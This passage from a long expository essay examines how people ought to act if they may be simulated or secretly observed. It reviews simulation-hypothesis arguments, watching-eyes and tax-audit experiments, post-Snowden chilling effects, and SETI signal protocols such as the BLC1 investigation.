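| Live a praiseworthy life | They reward and punish people by their own morals | They have no interest in judging us |

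The advice to live for today is the best supported, because it depends on how long simulations last and not on what the simulators enjoy. The simulators might end a simulation because they are bored, have run out of money or have found what they were looking for. Whatever the reason, the possibility that it will end makes the future worth a little less to the people inside.

The advice about famous people is much weaker. It assumes that simulators play parts in the simulation, prefer famous parts, and end the simulation when they stop enjoying it. If each assumption has an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, a 1 percent credence in a simulation becomes a 1 in 800 credence in a simulation of this kind. The probability falls further because the celebrity you have met must also be one of the simulators, and your company must affect how much they enjoy the simulation.

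Being entertaining could even backfire, because a researcher studying ordinary life would have no use for people who were putting on a show. The philosopher Preston Greene points out in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020) that someone who wants to experience the First World War needs only one simulation or a few, while someone studying its causes needs a very large number with different starting conditions. He concludes that we should not assume we are more likely to be in an entertainment simulation than in a research one. If the two kinds are equally likely and drama helps in one as much as it hurts in the other, there is no reason to be more dramatic.

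Hanson's advice about belief itself has a similar problem. He says that if the simulators tend to end a simulation once enough people in it are confident they are simulated, we should discourage that belief. But he adds that if many people in the simulators' own past said they were probably simulated, it might be a problem if too few of us said so. To follow this advice, someone would have to know how common the belief was in a history she has never seen.

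### When finding out could be fatal

Investigating most possible observers would at worst waste time or money, but Greene argues that investigating whether we live in a simulation could end the world.

Greene has in mind a test that the physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage proposed in 2012. A simulation with finite resources might divide space and time into a grid, and the grid might leave a pattern in the highest-energy cosmic rays. Finding no pattern would be only weak evidence against a simulation, since a better one could have a grid that leaves no detectable trace. Greene thinks the danger lies in finding the pattern, which would cause a sensation.

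Suppose the simulators are studying how world wars affect political systems. They need their simulated people to behave as people in an ordinary world would. If those people discover that they live in a simulation and this changes the course of history, the data become useless. The simulators might then end the simulation, just as programmers today usually terminate a program that has gone wrong. Greene compares testing whether we live in a simulation to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. Philosophers can go on arguing about simulations, he says, because people in an unsimulated world would have the same arguments.

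The risk is a product of three probabilities:

risk = s × t × k

The risk that the test ends the world is s × t × k, where s is the credence that we are in a simulation, t is the chance that the test would reveal it if we are, and k is the chance that the simulators would then end the world. If s is 1 percent, t is 1 in 1,000 and k is 10 percent, the risk is 1 in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for an experiment on cosmic rays. But if s is 0.1 percent, t is 1 in a million and k is 1 percent, the expected number of deaths is 0.08. These figures are all invented, and nobody has a good way to choose between them.

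A comment on Bostrom's website, *The Simulation Argument*, gives a reason to think that t is tiny. Even the earliest simulations complex enough to contain observers would probably use shortcuts that left no grid to find. A tiny t makes the test safer but less useful. If the only reason to run it is to learn whether we are in a simulation, s and t scale the benefit and the danger equally, so they cancel out, and the choice depends on whether the knowledge would be worth a k chance of the world ending. A physicist who wants the cosmic-ray data for other reasons has a stronger case for running the test, because she gets most of the benefit even if t is close to zero.

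Objections to k are therefore more important. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024), in *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, argue that simulators might be just as interested in simulated worlds as in unsimulated ones, especially if they suspect that they are simulated themselves. Simulators might even shut down worlds whose inhabitants seemed unlikely to discover that they were simulated, in which case running the test would be safer. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham also argue that the discovery would change ordinary events little. That seems plausible, since people would still need to eat, work and look after their children, though politics and religion might change a good deal.

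The simulators also have an alternative to ending the world. A commenter on Aaronson's blog suggests that they could detect the discovery, rewind the simulation and fix the glitch. Greene argues that large modifications, such as changing the laws of physics, would spoil the research. But hiding one odd pattern in cosmic rays is a small change that would save the data, and we would never know it had happened.

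Many people tell Greene that his argument is a version of Pascal's wager. He replies that it uses finite stakes and a specific hypothesis supported by some evidence, namely how people use simulations now. That answers the objections to infinite value, but it doesn't fully answer the problem of opposite possibilities, which can cancel finite stakes too. Greene dismisses the idea that the simulators might reward the discovery by moving us to paradise, because we can't predict their morals, but we can't predict their research interests much better.

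His warning shows that a physicist who treats the simulation hypothesis as likely enough to test can't ignore what it implies about the test, but it doesn't show that testing is more dangerous than leaving the question alone.

### Building simulations of our own

Greene sees a related danger in running simulations of our ancestors. Simulated people who built their own simulations would use up the original computer's resources, and if those simulations contained further simulations, the demand could grow without limit. The easiest solution would be to shut down any simulated world that was about to start running its own simulations.

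He illustrates the choice with Margaret, a computer scientist whose program can run millions of simulations of her past life. To prevent endless nesting, the program terminates any simulated Margaret who decides to run it. Running the program is worth 1 to the real Margaret, who gets the results, and −1 to a simulated Margaret, who is terminated. Not running it is worth 0.

If Margaret runs the program, the simulated Margarets probably make the same choice for the same reasons, so she is almost certainly one of them. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what is likely to be true if you perform it. By that standard, running the program has an expected utility of nearly −1, so she shouldn't run it. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would cause, and here it may give no stable answer, because the surer she is that she will run the program, the more likely it is that she is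 simulated and that running it would kill her, while growing confidence that she won't run it makes running it look safer.

If advanced civilisations reason as Margaret should under evidential decision theory, they don't run such simulations, and we are probably not in one. The argument for caution is therefore also evidence that the risk is low. Greene admits that real civilisations differ from Margaret in many ways. For example, they might allow some nesting, or some of their members might run simulations recklessly.

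### Helping now or helping later

Some people who try to do as much good as possible prioritise the far future, because it could contain vastly more people than are alive today. Tomasik argues that the possibility that we live in a simulation greatly weakens their case. Most simulations of a world like ours probably end before it colonises space, since simulating an advanced civilisation takes enormous computing power. In such a simulation, work aimed at the far future achieves nothing, while relieving suffering today still helps.

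He estimates how much better it is to aim at the far future than at the near term:

ratio = T × D / (E/N + F)

T is how much more a given amount of experience matters in the far future, because it could be more intense and easier to improve. Tomasik uses 10,000. D adjusts for the greater difficulty of doing good that far ahead, and he uses 1 in 1,000. E/N is the amount of experience on Earth in the near term divided by the amount an advanced civilisation would produce, perhaps 10^−30. F is the share of that later experience in simulations of planets at roughly our stage. He estimates F at 1 in a million, but thinks it could be anywhere from nearly 100 percent to below 10^−15.

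| Share of future experience in such simulations (F) | Far future compared with near term |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^31 times better |
| 10^−15 | 10^16 times better |
| 1 in a million | 10 million times better |
| 100% | 10 times better |

Helping the far future is still better in every row, as Tomasik accepts for his own estimate, but by far less than if there were no simulations. Helping now would be better only if T were much lower than he assumes, or if steering the far future were much harder. If D were 1 in 100 billion, for example, helping now would be ten times better in the third row.

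This doesn't require a high credence in simulation. If there is only a 1 percent chance that F is around 1 in a million, and otherwise there are almost no such simulations, the ratio rises to at most about a billion, which is still tiny compared with 10^31.

The low credence is enough only because Tomasik thinks of a person as deciding for all her copies at once. If she helps someone today, every simulated copy of her does the same, so the good is multiplied by the number of copies. He concedes that someone who thinks of herself as only one copy might reasonably reply that she has a fair chance of being in the real world, where the far future is so large that it dominates her calculation. People who reject his view of copies can therefore accept his figures and still prioritize the far future.

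Tomasik and Hanson both conclude that the present should count for more, but they disagree about strangers. Hanson says to care less about them because they may be fakes, while Tomasik says to help them now because the help may be repeated in many worlds. Tomasik is considering simulations that model most of the people and animals on Earth, and Hanson is considering ones that model only a few people well. Someone who doesn't know which kind she might be in has no clear reason to become more or less generous.

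Even Tomasik's advice can depend on how the simulators use their computers. He worries that reducing the number of wild animals to prevent their suffering might free up computing power for more simulated Earths, which would contain more suffering animals.

### What a 1 percent credence changes

Schwitzgebel's 1 percent covers every scenario in which many of his ordinary beliefs are badly wrong, including that he is dreaming. He gives only about 0.1 percent to a small or unstable simulation. A large, stable one isn't included in the 1 percent, because his house, his friends and his past would still be much as he thinks they are. So someone who accepts Bostrom's 1 in 3 but expects the simulation to be large and to last may have little reason to change her plans.

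He tested his view on choices from his own life. One Sunday, he couldn't decide between weeding his garden and reading a book by Jorge Luis Borges. He gives each option a value of 3, but most of the benefit of weeding comes later. He then adds a 1 percent chance of a sceptical scenario, in which there is a 50 percent chance that the later benefits never arrive. This lowers the value of reading to 2.995 and the value of weeding to 2.980. He read the book. If weeding had been worth even 0.02 more at the start, he should have weeded.

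On another day, while walking across an empty campus, he jumped in case he was dreaming and could fly. He puts his credence in dreaming at about 0.3 percent, and he values flying at +100 and a failed jump while awake at −0.1. If he had an even chance of flying in a dream, the jump had an expected value of about +0.05. The break-even credence on these figures is about 0.2 percent, so the jump was worthwhile only because he had been reading about dreams and was unusually suspicious. He didn't fly, but he enjoyed the jump.

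He didn't change his behaviour more when the stakes were higher. When his plane was descending through fog, he put the chance of a fatal crash at about 1 in a million. He then realised that, by his own reasoning, he was at least ten times more likely to die that day from being in a short simulation than in a crash. Since he could do nothing about either danger, he sat still. He also ignores the possibility of extremely unlikely gods when making decisions, because he thinks their possible rewards and punishments roughly cancel out.

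The change he likes least is giving another person's interests slightly less weight, which he has a reason to do if he is only 99.8 percent sure that she exists. But he may be even less sure of the distant future, so the same doubts can favour being kind today over pursuing money and a career. His clearest change is that he now calls himself an agnostic instead of an atheist, partly because anyone who ran a simulation would have the powers of a god.

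### If nobody can detect the simulation

Aaronson thinks the discussion has little to offer. If he could never tell, even in principle, whether he was in a simulation, he would rank it very low among his worries. He suggests that anyone who tells him to live differently because of it join the theologians, who were debating such questions long before computers existed. He doesn't see why it should matter whether we exist in the mind of God or in a Python program.

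The philosopher David Chalmers, who appeared on a panel with Aaronson, replied that the question is meaningful even if we can't answer it. If we ran a simulation, we could truthfully say that the people in it were simulated, whether or not they could ever find out. Aaronson was willing to call the question "pre-meaningful", but asked what difference the answer would make to how we should live or what we should expect to see.

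In Hanson's weighted average, an undetectable simulation does make a difference, because it may still be likely to end within ten years, which would make long-term plans worth less. A credence can therefore affect a decision even if no observation can change it. Aaronson's objection is much stronger against the rest of Hanson's list. To please the simulators, we would need to know what they like, and we can't learn that from a simulation that leaves no trace.

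Aaronson would change his mind if everyone saw the Windows error screen spread across the sky, or if a voice from a burning bush told him to free his fellow quantum computing researchers from bondage. One of his readers replied that anyone who hears such a voice should see a psychiatrist first. That is good advice for someone who hears the voice alone, because hallucinations are much more common than messages from outside the universe. It works less well for an error screen that billions of people photograph. But even the screen would show only that someone had great power over what we see, and unlike the voice, it wouldn't reveal what they wanted.

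## How people behave when they may be watched

To study how people behave when they may be watched, psychologists and economists have run many experiments using substitutes for a hidden observer such as an alien probe. They have hung pictures of eyes on walls and sent letters warning that an inspector may check. In 2013, a leak of American surveillance documents gave them an unplanned experiment on a national scale. The results show how people behave, but not whether it is rational to behave that way.

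The results can still show what people are reacting to. In the inspection game, people have more reason to obey a rule when they learn that the chance of a check has doubled, but not when they merely see a picture of an inspector. If they react to the picture, or react the same way to a small chance and a large one, then the strength of their reaction is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence.

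### Pictures of eyes

In *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) displayed a picture of either a pair of eyes or flowers in a university coffee room where people paid for drinks through an honesty box. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks when the picture showed eyes.

The photocopied eyes couldn't see anything, and the researchers put them up whether or not anyone was in the room to see who paid. As evidence of a watcher, the picture therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1. People who paid more because of it were responding to a sign of being watched, not to a higher chance of being watched. The eyes may also have reminded some people to pay, which a picture of flowers would not have done.

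The researchers didn't record individual payments, so nobody can tell whether takings rose because more people paid or because the same people each paid more. For this reason, Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019) left the coffee room out of their meta-analysis, *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?*, which combined the results of many such experiments.

Two meta-analyses of experiments with pictures of eyes seem to contradict each other. One, *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017), looked at whether people who saw eyes or similar cues gave more to charities or strangers. Many of the experiments used the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much, if any, to give to another. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Northover reports that people who saw the cues did not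 give significantly more money (26 experiments, 2,732 participants) and were not significantly more likely to give something instead of nothing (27 experiments, 19,512 participants).

Dear and colleagues looked at antisocial behaviour, such as littering, lying and offering bribes. They combined 15 experiments and reported that pictures of eyes reduced it by 35 percent. This figure is a reduction in the odds, so the fall in the number of offenders is smaller. In one of the experiments, 36 percent of people in a café left litter when there were no eyes on display. Cutting those odds by 35 percent would bring the share down to 27 percent, or about a quarter fewer people. (The fall in that café was larger than average, to 19 percent.)

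Both results could be right, because the researchers measured different things. Dear and colleagues argue that generosity doesn't reliably improve a person's reputation. They cite experiments in which people thought better of a man who gave the suggested amount for a charity concert ticket than of one who gave less, but giving more than the suggested amount didn't raise their opinion further. Stealing and littering, however, reliably make a person look bad. Someone who feels watched therefore has a clearer reason to avoid misbehaving than to be especially generous.

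This explanation is plausible, but the individual results fit it only partly. Four of the five experiments on littering that Dear and colleagues included found a clear reduction, but four of the five also came from the team behind the coffee-room study. Only one of the six experiments on lying, cheating and bribery found a clear reduction, even though people who lie also risk their reputations. The evidence that pictures of eyes reduce littering is fairly good, but the evidence for other misconduct is much weaker.

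Dear and colleagues also cite earlier reviews which found that security cameras reduce crime by only 16 percent. If people responded mainly to the chance of being caught, a working camera should deter them more than a picture. But the comparison is biased against cameras, because a burglar has more to gain from his crime than a café customer has from leaving a cup on the table.

These effects are hard to measure, even in the largest single study. The charity Keep Britain Tidy put up posters of eyes to stop people leaving dog mess on the ground. The mess fell by 44 to 50 percent, both where the posters were and in neighbouring areas. Dear and colleagues used the neighbouring areas as a control, and by that comparison the posters made things slightly worse. Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, counts the same campaign as a success. He could be right if owners who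 saw a poster also cleaned up in the neighbouring areas. But if something else, such as the weather, reduced the mess everywhere, the posters may have done nothing.

The dog study also changes the overall result. When Dear and colleagues added it and two others that used written warnings, the reduction was 12 percent if they assumed that eyes have the same effect everywhere, and 35 percent if they allowed the effect to differ from place to place. The first figure is lower because the dog study is so large that it dominates the average. In one of the added studies, signs at bicycle racks carried a police logo and the words "Cycle Thieves We're Watching You". A thief who read this claim about police activity would have reason to take notice even if the sign had no eyes on it.

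### Do the eyes still work in newer experiments?

Nettle wrote his 2022 post because two books had described the coffee-room result as one that failed to replicate. He replied that most of the failures came from laboratory games, where people know an experimenter is studying them and many are generous anyway. A picture of eyes adds little there. He expects it to work when people are going about their business, don't know they are in an experiment, have few people watching them, and seldom behave well without prompting. He knew of no direct replication of the coffee-room study, though he admitted he hadn't kept up with the research.

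Carbon and Hesslinger (2011) re-examined the honesty-box method in *Bateson et al.'s (2006) Cues-of-Being-Watched Paradigm Revisited*, and Dear and colleagues list their paper among those that found no consistent effect.

Nettle's distinction is reasonable, but field experiments don't all support it. In *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behavior among anonymous strangers*, Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues (2018) found that surveillance cues did not make people more altruistic when they didn't know that anyone was monitoring them and could expect nothing in return. However, Nettle cites a study in a Japanese tavern in which images of eyes increased donations to charity.

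Laboratory and online experiments have mostly failed to show that artificial cues of being watched, such as pictures of eyes, make people give more. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* reports an experiment with 1,535 people in which none of the cues raised donations. *No effect of 'watching eyes'* (Rotella, Sparks and colleagues, 2021) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect with 355 participants. But real observation didn't raise giving in that experiment either, so it is weak evidence about whether people mistake a picture for a watcher.

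*Does observability affect prosociality?*, a meta-analysis of many ways of making people visible to others, found that observation generally makes people only slightly more kind and cooperative. The effect was only slightly larger when people were openly observed than when they merely had a sense of being observed. Across 216 results from 91 articles, pictures of eyes also had a small positive effect, equivalent to raising the odds of the desired behaviour by about a quarter. The coffee-room result of nearly three times as much money therefore probably overestimates the usual effect of pictures of eyes.

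Eyes may influence people even when they are only imagined. *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* reports that people who imagined a pair of eyes said they would give more to charity, but not more to a stranger. They also felt more visible, but that feeling didn't explain the increase. Imagining the eyes seems to have reminded them of what society expects. If pictures of eyes work the same way, their effect is weaker evidence that people believe in a watcher than it first appears.

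In most of these experiments, people lost little by responding to a false sign that they were being watched. They paid for a coffee they should have paid for anyway, or carried their rubbish to a bin. By the smoke detector principle, a habit of behaving well at any hint of a face could be worthwhile if most apparent faces belong to real people. Responding to such weak signs would be a bad way to make decisions about careers or savings, where acting on a false alarm does more harm.

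### Warnings about tax

A letter from a tax office is a better test of whether people respond to probabilities, because it can state the chance of a check. It also involves real money. Researchers have run experiments of this kind in several countries:

| Place | Who received letters | What they learned about the chance of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 1,724 taxpayers | An official would closely examine their returns |
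| Austria | About 48,000 suspected evaders of the broadcasting fee | In some letters, that the risk of detection was high |
| Denmark | Taxpayers from an earlier audit study | The chance of an audit was 0, 50 or 100 percent |
| Uruguay | 20,440 small and medium-sized firms | In some letters, a numerical chance of an audit |

In *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian (2001) compared how tax payments changed from the previous year among people who did and did not get a letter in the 1995 Minnesota experiment. People on low and middle incomes paid more on average after the warning. The increase was much larger for those with more opportunity to evade tax, such as the self-employed and farmers. Among those with little opportunity, it was too small to distinguish from chance. The inspection game predicts this difference, since people who are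 not hiding anything have no reason to change their behavior when an inspection becomes certain.

High-income taxpayers did the opposite. Their reported income fell sharply compared with that of similar people who got no letter. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, suggest that these taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. Suppose an auditor will demand $120,000 in tax and is likely to settle halfway between that figure and the taxpayer's. If she reports owing $80,000, she will probably pay $100,000. If she reports $60,000, she will probably pay $90,000. She has little reason to make such a low offer unless she expects to negotiate, and the letter leads her to expect that. The researchers devised this explanation after seeing a surprising result, so it needs separate testing, but it shows how a warning can make some people defensive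 instead of obedient.

The Minnesota letters all warned that scrutiny was nearly certain, so the experiment shows that people respond to such a warning, but not whether a 50 percent chance of scrutiny would have changed their behavior half as much.

Austrian households with a television or radio had to pay a broadcasting fee of more than €200 a year, and some avoided it by never registering. *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field* describes a 2005 experiment in which Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler varied the letters that the collection agency sent to suspected evaders. The sample was 50,498 people, of whom 95 percent received a letter, according to The Decision Lab's *How legal messaging increased TV and radio license fee compliance by 15%*. There were six versions, according to a seminar summary by Traxler.

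Receiving any letter made people much more likely to register. Stressing the high risk of detection increased registration further, by 15 percent according to The Decision Lab. Adding an appeal to fairness had no effect. Telling people that most households pay didn't help overall either, but it had a weak positive effect in places where people believed evasion was common and so had the most to learn from it.

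An ordinary letter about an unpaid fee is good evidence for the person who gets it, because she learns that the agency has her address and suspects her. Her chance of getting caught has gone up even if the letter doesn't mention it, so the letter's effect may be more than a reaction to a mere sign. The extra effect of threatening a "high" chance of getting caught is harder to interpret, because one reader could take "high" to mean 20 percent and another 80 percent.

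### When people know the number

Economists usually assume that taxpayers reason like the players in the inspection game. If hiding some income saves a firm $1,000 in tax and getting caught would bring a $3,000 bill, the firm should cheat when the chance of an audit is 25 percent and be honest when it is 50 percent. The gain from cheating varies between firms, but among thousands of them, more should comply at 50 percent than at 25 percent.

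In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023), Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues worked with Uruguay's tax authority to test how firms respond to different chances of an audit. The firms that received their letters together paid more than $200 million a year in tax. Some letters gave an audit rate that the researchers had calculated from a random sample of similar firms, so two nearly identical firms could receive different figures. Other letters told one group of firms that they had a 25 percent chance of an audit and another group that they had a 50 percent chance.

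Firms paid more tax after reading about audits, but those told the probability of an audit was high didn't respond noticeably more than those told it was low. The researchers compare audits to scarecrows, which frighten birds without showing how often the farmer comes by.

The letter could again have been evidence, since a firm might reasonably wonder why the tax office was writing to it. That could explain why firms reacted to the letters, but not why the figures in them made so little difference. A firm that had expected a 40 percent chance of an audit and read that the rate was 10 percent should have been relieved. Some owners may not have believed the figures or read that far. Thinking about audits seems to have mattered more to owners than how likely audits were.

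NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* describes how researchers randomly assigned taxpayers a 0, 50 or 100 percent chance of having their 2008 returns audited and told them the probability in advance. The warnings raised reported income, more so at 100 percent than at 50 percent.

The Danish and Uruguayan results may be compatible. People can easily tell a certain audit from a possible one, but a 25 percent chance and a 50 percent chance can both feel like "maybe". The results may also differ because the Danish taxpayers were individuals and the Uruguayan recipients were firms. Uruguay is the closer comparison for reports of hidden observers, because such reports never make an observer certain. If business owners with money at stake respond alike to 25 percent and 50 percent chances of an audit, newspaper readers probably won't respond very differently to a 1 in 100 chance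 of alien probes and a 1 in 10,000 chance.

People can respond strongly to the chance of detection when they know it from experience. In the Danish study, income that only the taxpayer reported made up about 5 percent of all income but 87 percent of the evasion that auditors found. Employers and banks report most of the rest directly to the tax office, so people have little to gain by hiding it. Per krone, auditors found more than 100 times as much evasion in self-reported income as in other income. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the self-employed and other people, but it is far too large to come from a general habit of honesty. Danes have had years to learn what the tax office can see, whereas nobody has had the chance to learn what an alien probe can see or what it does about it.

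### After the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents confirmed many people's suspicion that the American government was monitoring the internet. Researchers could then look for a *chilling effect*, in which people avoid lawful activities because someone may be watching.

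Alex Marthews, who ran a privacy campaign group, and Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, disagreed about what they would find. Marthews thought people might change what they searched for online, but Tucker expected no change because people might not care, or might already have allowed for the possibility of surveillance, as she explains in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. The second reason follows from Bayes' rule. If you were already 90 percent sure that the government could see your searches, becoming 99 percent sure should hardly affect what you type, but if you had put the chance at 5 percent, the same evidence should affect you far more.

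*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google Trends data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. Some terms came from a Department of Homeland Security list for monitoring social media, and others were fairly neutral. Independent raters judged how sensitive each term was. After the surveillance disclosures, searches for terms that people might expect to get them into trouble with the government fell by about 5 percent, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, which takes the figure from a later paper by Jonathon Penney. The drop seems to have lasted only a few months.

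People who think they may be watched cut back selectively on what they search for. Priceonomics reports that Americans didn't reduce their searches for personally sensitive terms, such as "escorts", although users in other countries did. Americans seem to have avoided searches they thought would interest the NSA. The NSA could see embarrassing searches just as easily, but those probably seemed less likely to lead to trouble.

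Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) used Wikipedia's public data on how often people view each article. He studied 48 articles related to terrorism, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban", according to the Washington Times (2016). Traffic fell immediately after June 2013, and its longer-term trend also changed. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research institute where Penney was a fellow, reports a fall of nearly 30 percent. Common Dreams' *Snowden Revelations Led to 'Chilling Effect' on Pursuit of Knowledge* (2016) reports 20 percent.

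The same data can produce both figures, depending on the comparison. In an invented example, monthly views rise steadily from 80,000 to 100,000 before the disclosures, then drop to 72,000 and stay there. That is 20 percent below the earlier average of 90,000, but 28 percent below the level just before the drop. Which figure is better depends on whether the rise would have continued, levelled off or reversed without the disclosures.

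Nobody can observe what would have happened to Wikipedia's traffic without Snowden's disclosures, which is the main weakness of before-and-after studies. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, less than two months before the disclosures, could have brought extra readers to articles on terrorism who would soon have stopped reading them anyway. Penney himself notes that chilling effects interact with events such as wars. Search engines can also change how high they rank Wikipedia, which would alter its traffic even if nobody was afraid.

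Two other pieces of evidence make a chilling effect more likely. Citizen Lab reports that traffic fell further for the topics that survey respondents considered most sensitive. Marthews and Tucker compared sensitive search terms with neutral ones, which helps rule out a general fall in searching. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the most sensitive terrorism topics may also be those that gain the most readers after an attack. A modest chilling effect is still the most natural explanation for both results, though its exact size is uncertain.

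A fall in traffic also doesn't show that people stopped reading. They may have used another website or a search engine that keeps no records. If so, they hid the reading that the observer might object to instead of giving it up, and would have lost much less.

Surveys suggest that most people carried on much as before, even after official documents about the surveillance programmes made the front pages. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (2015) found that 87 percent of Americans had heard about the programmes. Of those, 25 percent said they had changed their use of technology "a great deal" or "somewhat", and 17 percent said the same about their use of search engines. People's memories of their own habits are unreliable, and some may have exaggerated to appear careful.

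The people who changed their behavior may have been right to do so. A reader who skips an article about car bombs gives up very little, so even a tiny chance of a police investigation could justify skipping it, as with the joke about the president. But the losses add up across millions of people, and some fall on others. The Intercept (2016) quotes Penney's concern that a public too frightened to read about terrorism can't debate it properly.

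### When the observer's wishes are unknown

The people in these studies knew, or thought they knew, what the observer wanted. The coffee drinkers knew they should pay, and the taxpayers knew they should declare their income. The Americans who avoided terrorism-related searches had a good idea of what the NSA was looking for. A person who wanted to behave differently because an alien probe might be watching wouldn't know what to change.

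Dear and colleagues mention a theory that belief in all-seeing gods arose because it made people feel watched even when they were alone, which helped groups too large for neighbours to monitor everyone. Such gods usually come with commandments and priests to explain them. Someone who feels watched by an observer with no known commandments may fall back on the standards of her own society, as the people who imagined eyes seem to have done when they promised more to charity. Following those standards may make her a better neighbour, but she has no reason to think it will please the observer.

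Even when people know what the observer wants, a warning can push them in opposite directions, as it did with richer and poorer taxpayers in Minnesota. When they don't know what the observer wants, their reactions are even harder to predict. After a credible report of alien probes, some people might give more to charity, others might stop posting online, and others might try to attract the probes' attention.

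The studies are more useful for predicting how strongly other people will react, which matters because Cowen's best reason for acting was that others will respond. The Snowden disclosures were much better evidence than Burchett's warnings, and the observer they revealed was identifiable and had the power to arrest people. Yet the disclosures reduced searches for sensitive terms by about 5 percent for a few months. Someone who expects an unconfirmed report of alien probes to transform how people live would need to explain why it would do more. A panic is still possible, since people can frighten each other in a way that a tax letter or a news story about the NSA did not. But if the Uruguayan firms are a guide, the strength of people's reactions will depend more on how often they hear about the probes than on how likely the probes are to exist.

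## How scientific bodies match their response to the evidence

Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) expect to record signals that look artificial but turn out to be false alarms. Since 1989 they have had written rules, agreed in advance, for handling such signals. The current version is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026), which is voluntary and replaces a version from 2010. It covers *technosignatures*, which are observable evidence of alien technology, such as a laser, an artefact or a very narrow radio signal.

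Someone who finds a possible technosignature should first try to confirm it, ideally with help from other organisations that use different instruments. They don't have to announce these checks, but they may need to talk about them to stop rumours. If a signal they have reported turns out to have an ordinary cause, they should say so promptly. If the checks confirm the technosignature, they should tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General, and publish the data. They should not reply to it until governments and others have discussed a reply through the United Nations and similar bodies.

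The rules require more evidence for actions that are harder to undo. A needless check wastes some telescope time. A false announcement damages astronomers' credibility, and nobody can recall a reply once it is sent. Delaying a reply matters little when the sender is far away. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light years from Earth, so an answer would take more than eight years to arrive, and two years of consultation would extend the wait to more than ten. A two-year delay could matter much more if the sender were orbiting Earth.

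### Gaps in the rules

The rule against replying is the least settled part of the protocol. The 1989 version, quoted in *SETI and Democracy* (2020), barred any response "until appropriate international consultations have taken place". According to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025), the drafters of the new version tried stricter wording in 2024 and softer wording in August 2025 before settling on a rule close to the original. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) calls it a "consensus", and its SETI committee voted to approve the text. But when Garrett and colleagues invited more than 350 people to comment on the August draft, only 30 did. No procedure for the consultations exists yet, so nobody knows how long a reply would have to wait.

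The declaration doesn't cover people who send messages into space without having detected anyone. It may not reach the person who makes the discovery either. Michael Garrett, who chairs the SETI committee, says in the Space.com article *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* that the discoverer will probably be an astronomer looking for something else.

The declaration also excludes UAP in the Earth's atmosphere, so it has no rules for a claim like Burchett's. Its reasoning still applies, though, so reading the Pentagon's files is easier to justify on weak evidence than quitting a job.

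### A radio signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri

In April 2019, astronomers pointed the Parkes radio telescope in Australia at Proxima Centauri to study the star's flares. Breakthrough Listen, a large SETI project, searched the same data for technosignatures and found a signal near 982 megahertz, which it named BLC1. In *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest*, Smith (2021) calls it "one of the most compelling candidates to date".

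Several features made the signal worth taking seriously. It was only a few hertz wide, narrower than any signal from a known natural source. It lasted about five hours, and its frequency drifted smoothly, as it would if the transmitter were on a rotating or orbiting body. It also seemed to disappear whenever the telescope turned away from the star.

Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, describe how they looked for an ordinary cause:

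| What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|
| The telescope and its recording equipment | Both were working normally |
| Registered transmitters in Australia | None at that frequency |
| Cars, aircraft, satellites and space probes | None moved in a way that fitted the drift |
| An asteroid that happened to be within 1 degree of the star | A transmitter on it would have drifted the other way |
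| The same star, in November 2020 and again in April and May 2021 | No signal |
| Other frequencies at the time of the original signal | 36 signals that looked like BLC1 and 27 mirror images of it |

In the last check, all 63 lookalikes also appeared when the telescope was pointing away from the star, so they came from human technology. BLC1 and three of the lookalikes were separated by multiples of about 2 megahertz, a common frequency for the oscillators that keep time in electronic devices. Sheikh and colleagues concluded that signals from ordinary electronics had mixed to produce BLC1, though they never identified the devices.

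Before that check, someone arguing by elimination, as Burchett does about UAP, could have correctly ruled out cars, aircraft, satellites and space probes, then concluded that BLC1 was alien. They would have been wrong because they hadn't considered the actual cause.

BLC1's apparent link to the star was also weaker evidence than it looked. The strength of the interference varied, and BLC1 happened to fade when the telescope turned away. The software had searched billions of channels for signals that behaved this way, so the coincidence was less surprising than it would have been for one signal chosen in advance. If each of the 64 related signals had a 1 in 100 chance of fading at the right times, there would be a 47 percent chance that at least one did.

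Failing to find BLC1 again was much less decisive, because a real transmitter could have been switched off. *A Search for Optical Laser Emission from Proxima Centauri* (2021) reports no laser light in 107 existing observations of the star, 29 of them from around the time of the signal. That result is also much less decisive, because aliens with a radio transmitter might not be using a laser.

The repeat observations took about 70 hours of telescope time, and the analysis appeared two and a half years after the signal. The work gave astronomers new software and a ten-step checklist for the next signal.

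### Multiplying importance by credibility

Astronomers also have a scale for telling the public how excited to be about a signal. Forgan, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rio 2.0*, revised an older version of this Rio Scale. A signal's score is:

R = Q × δ

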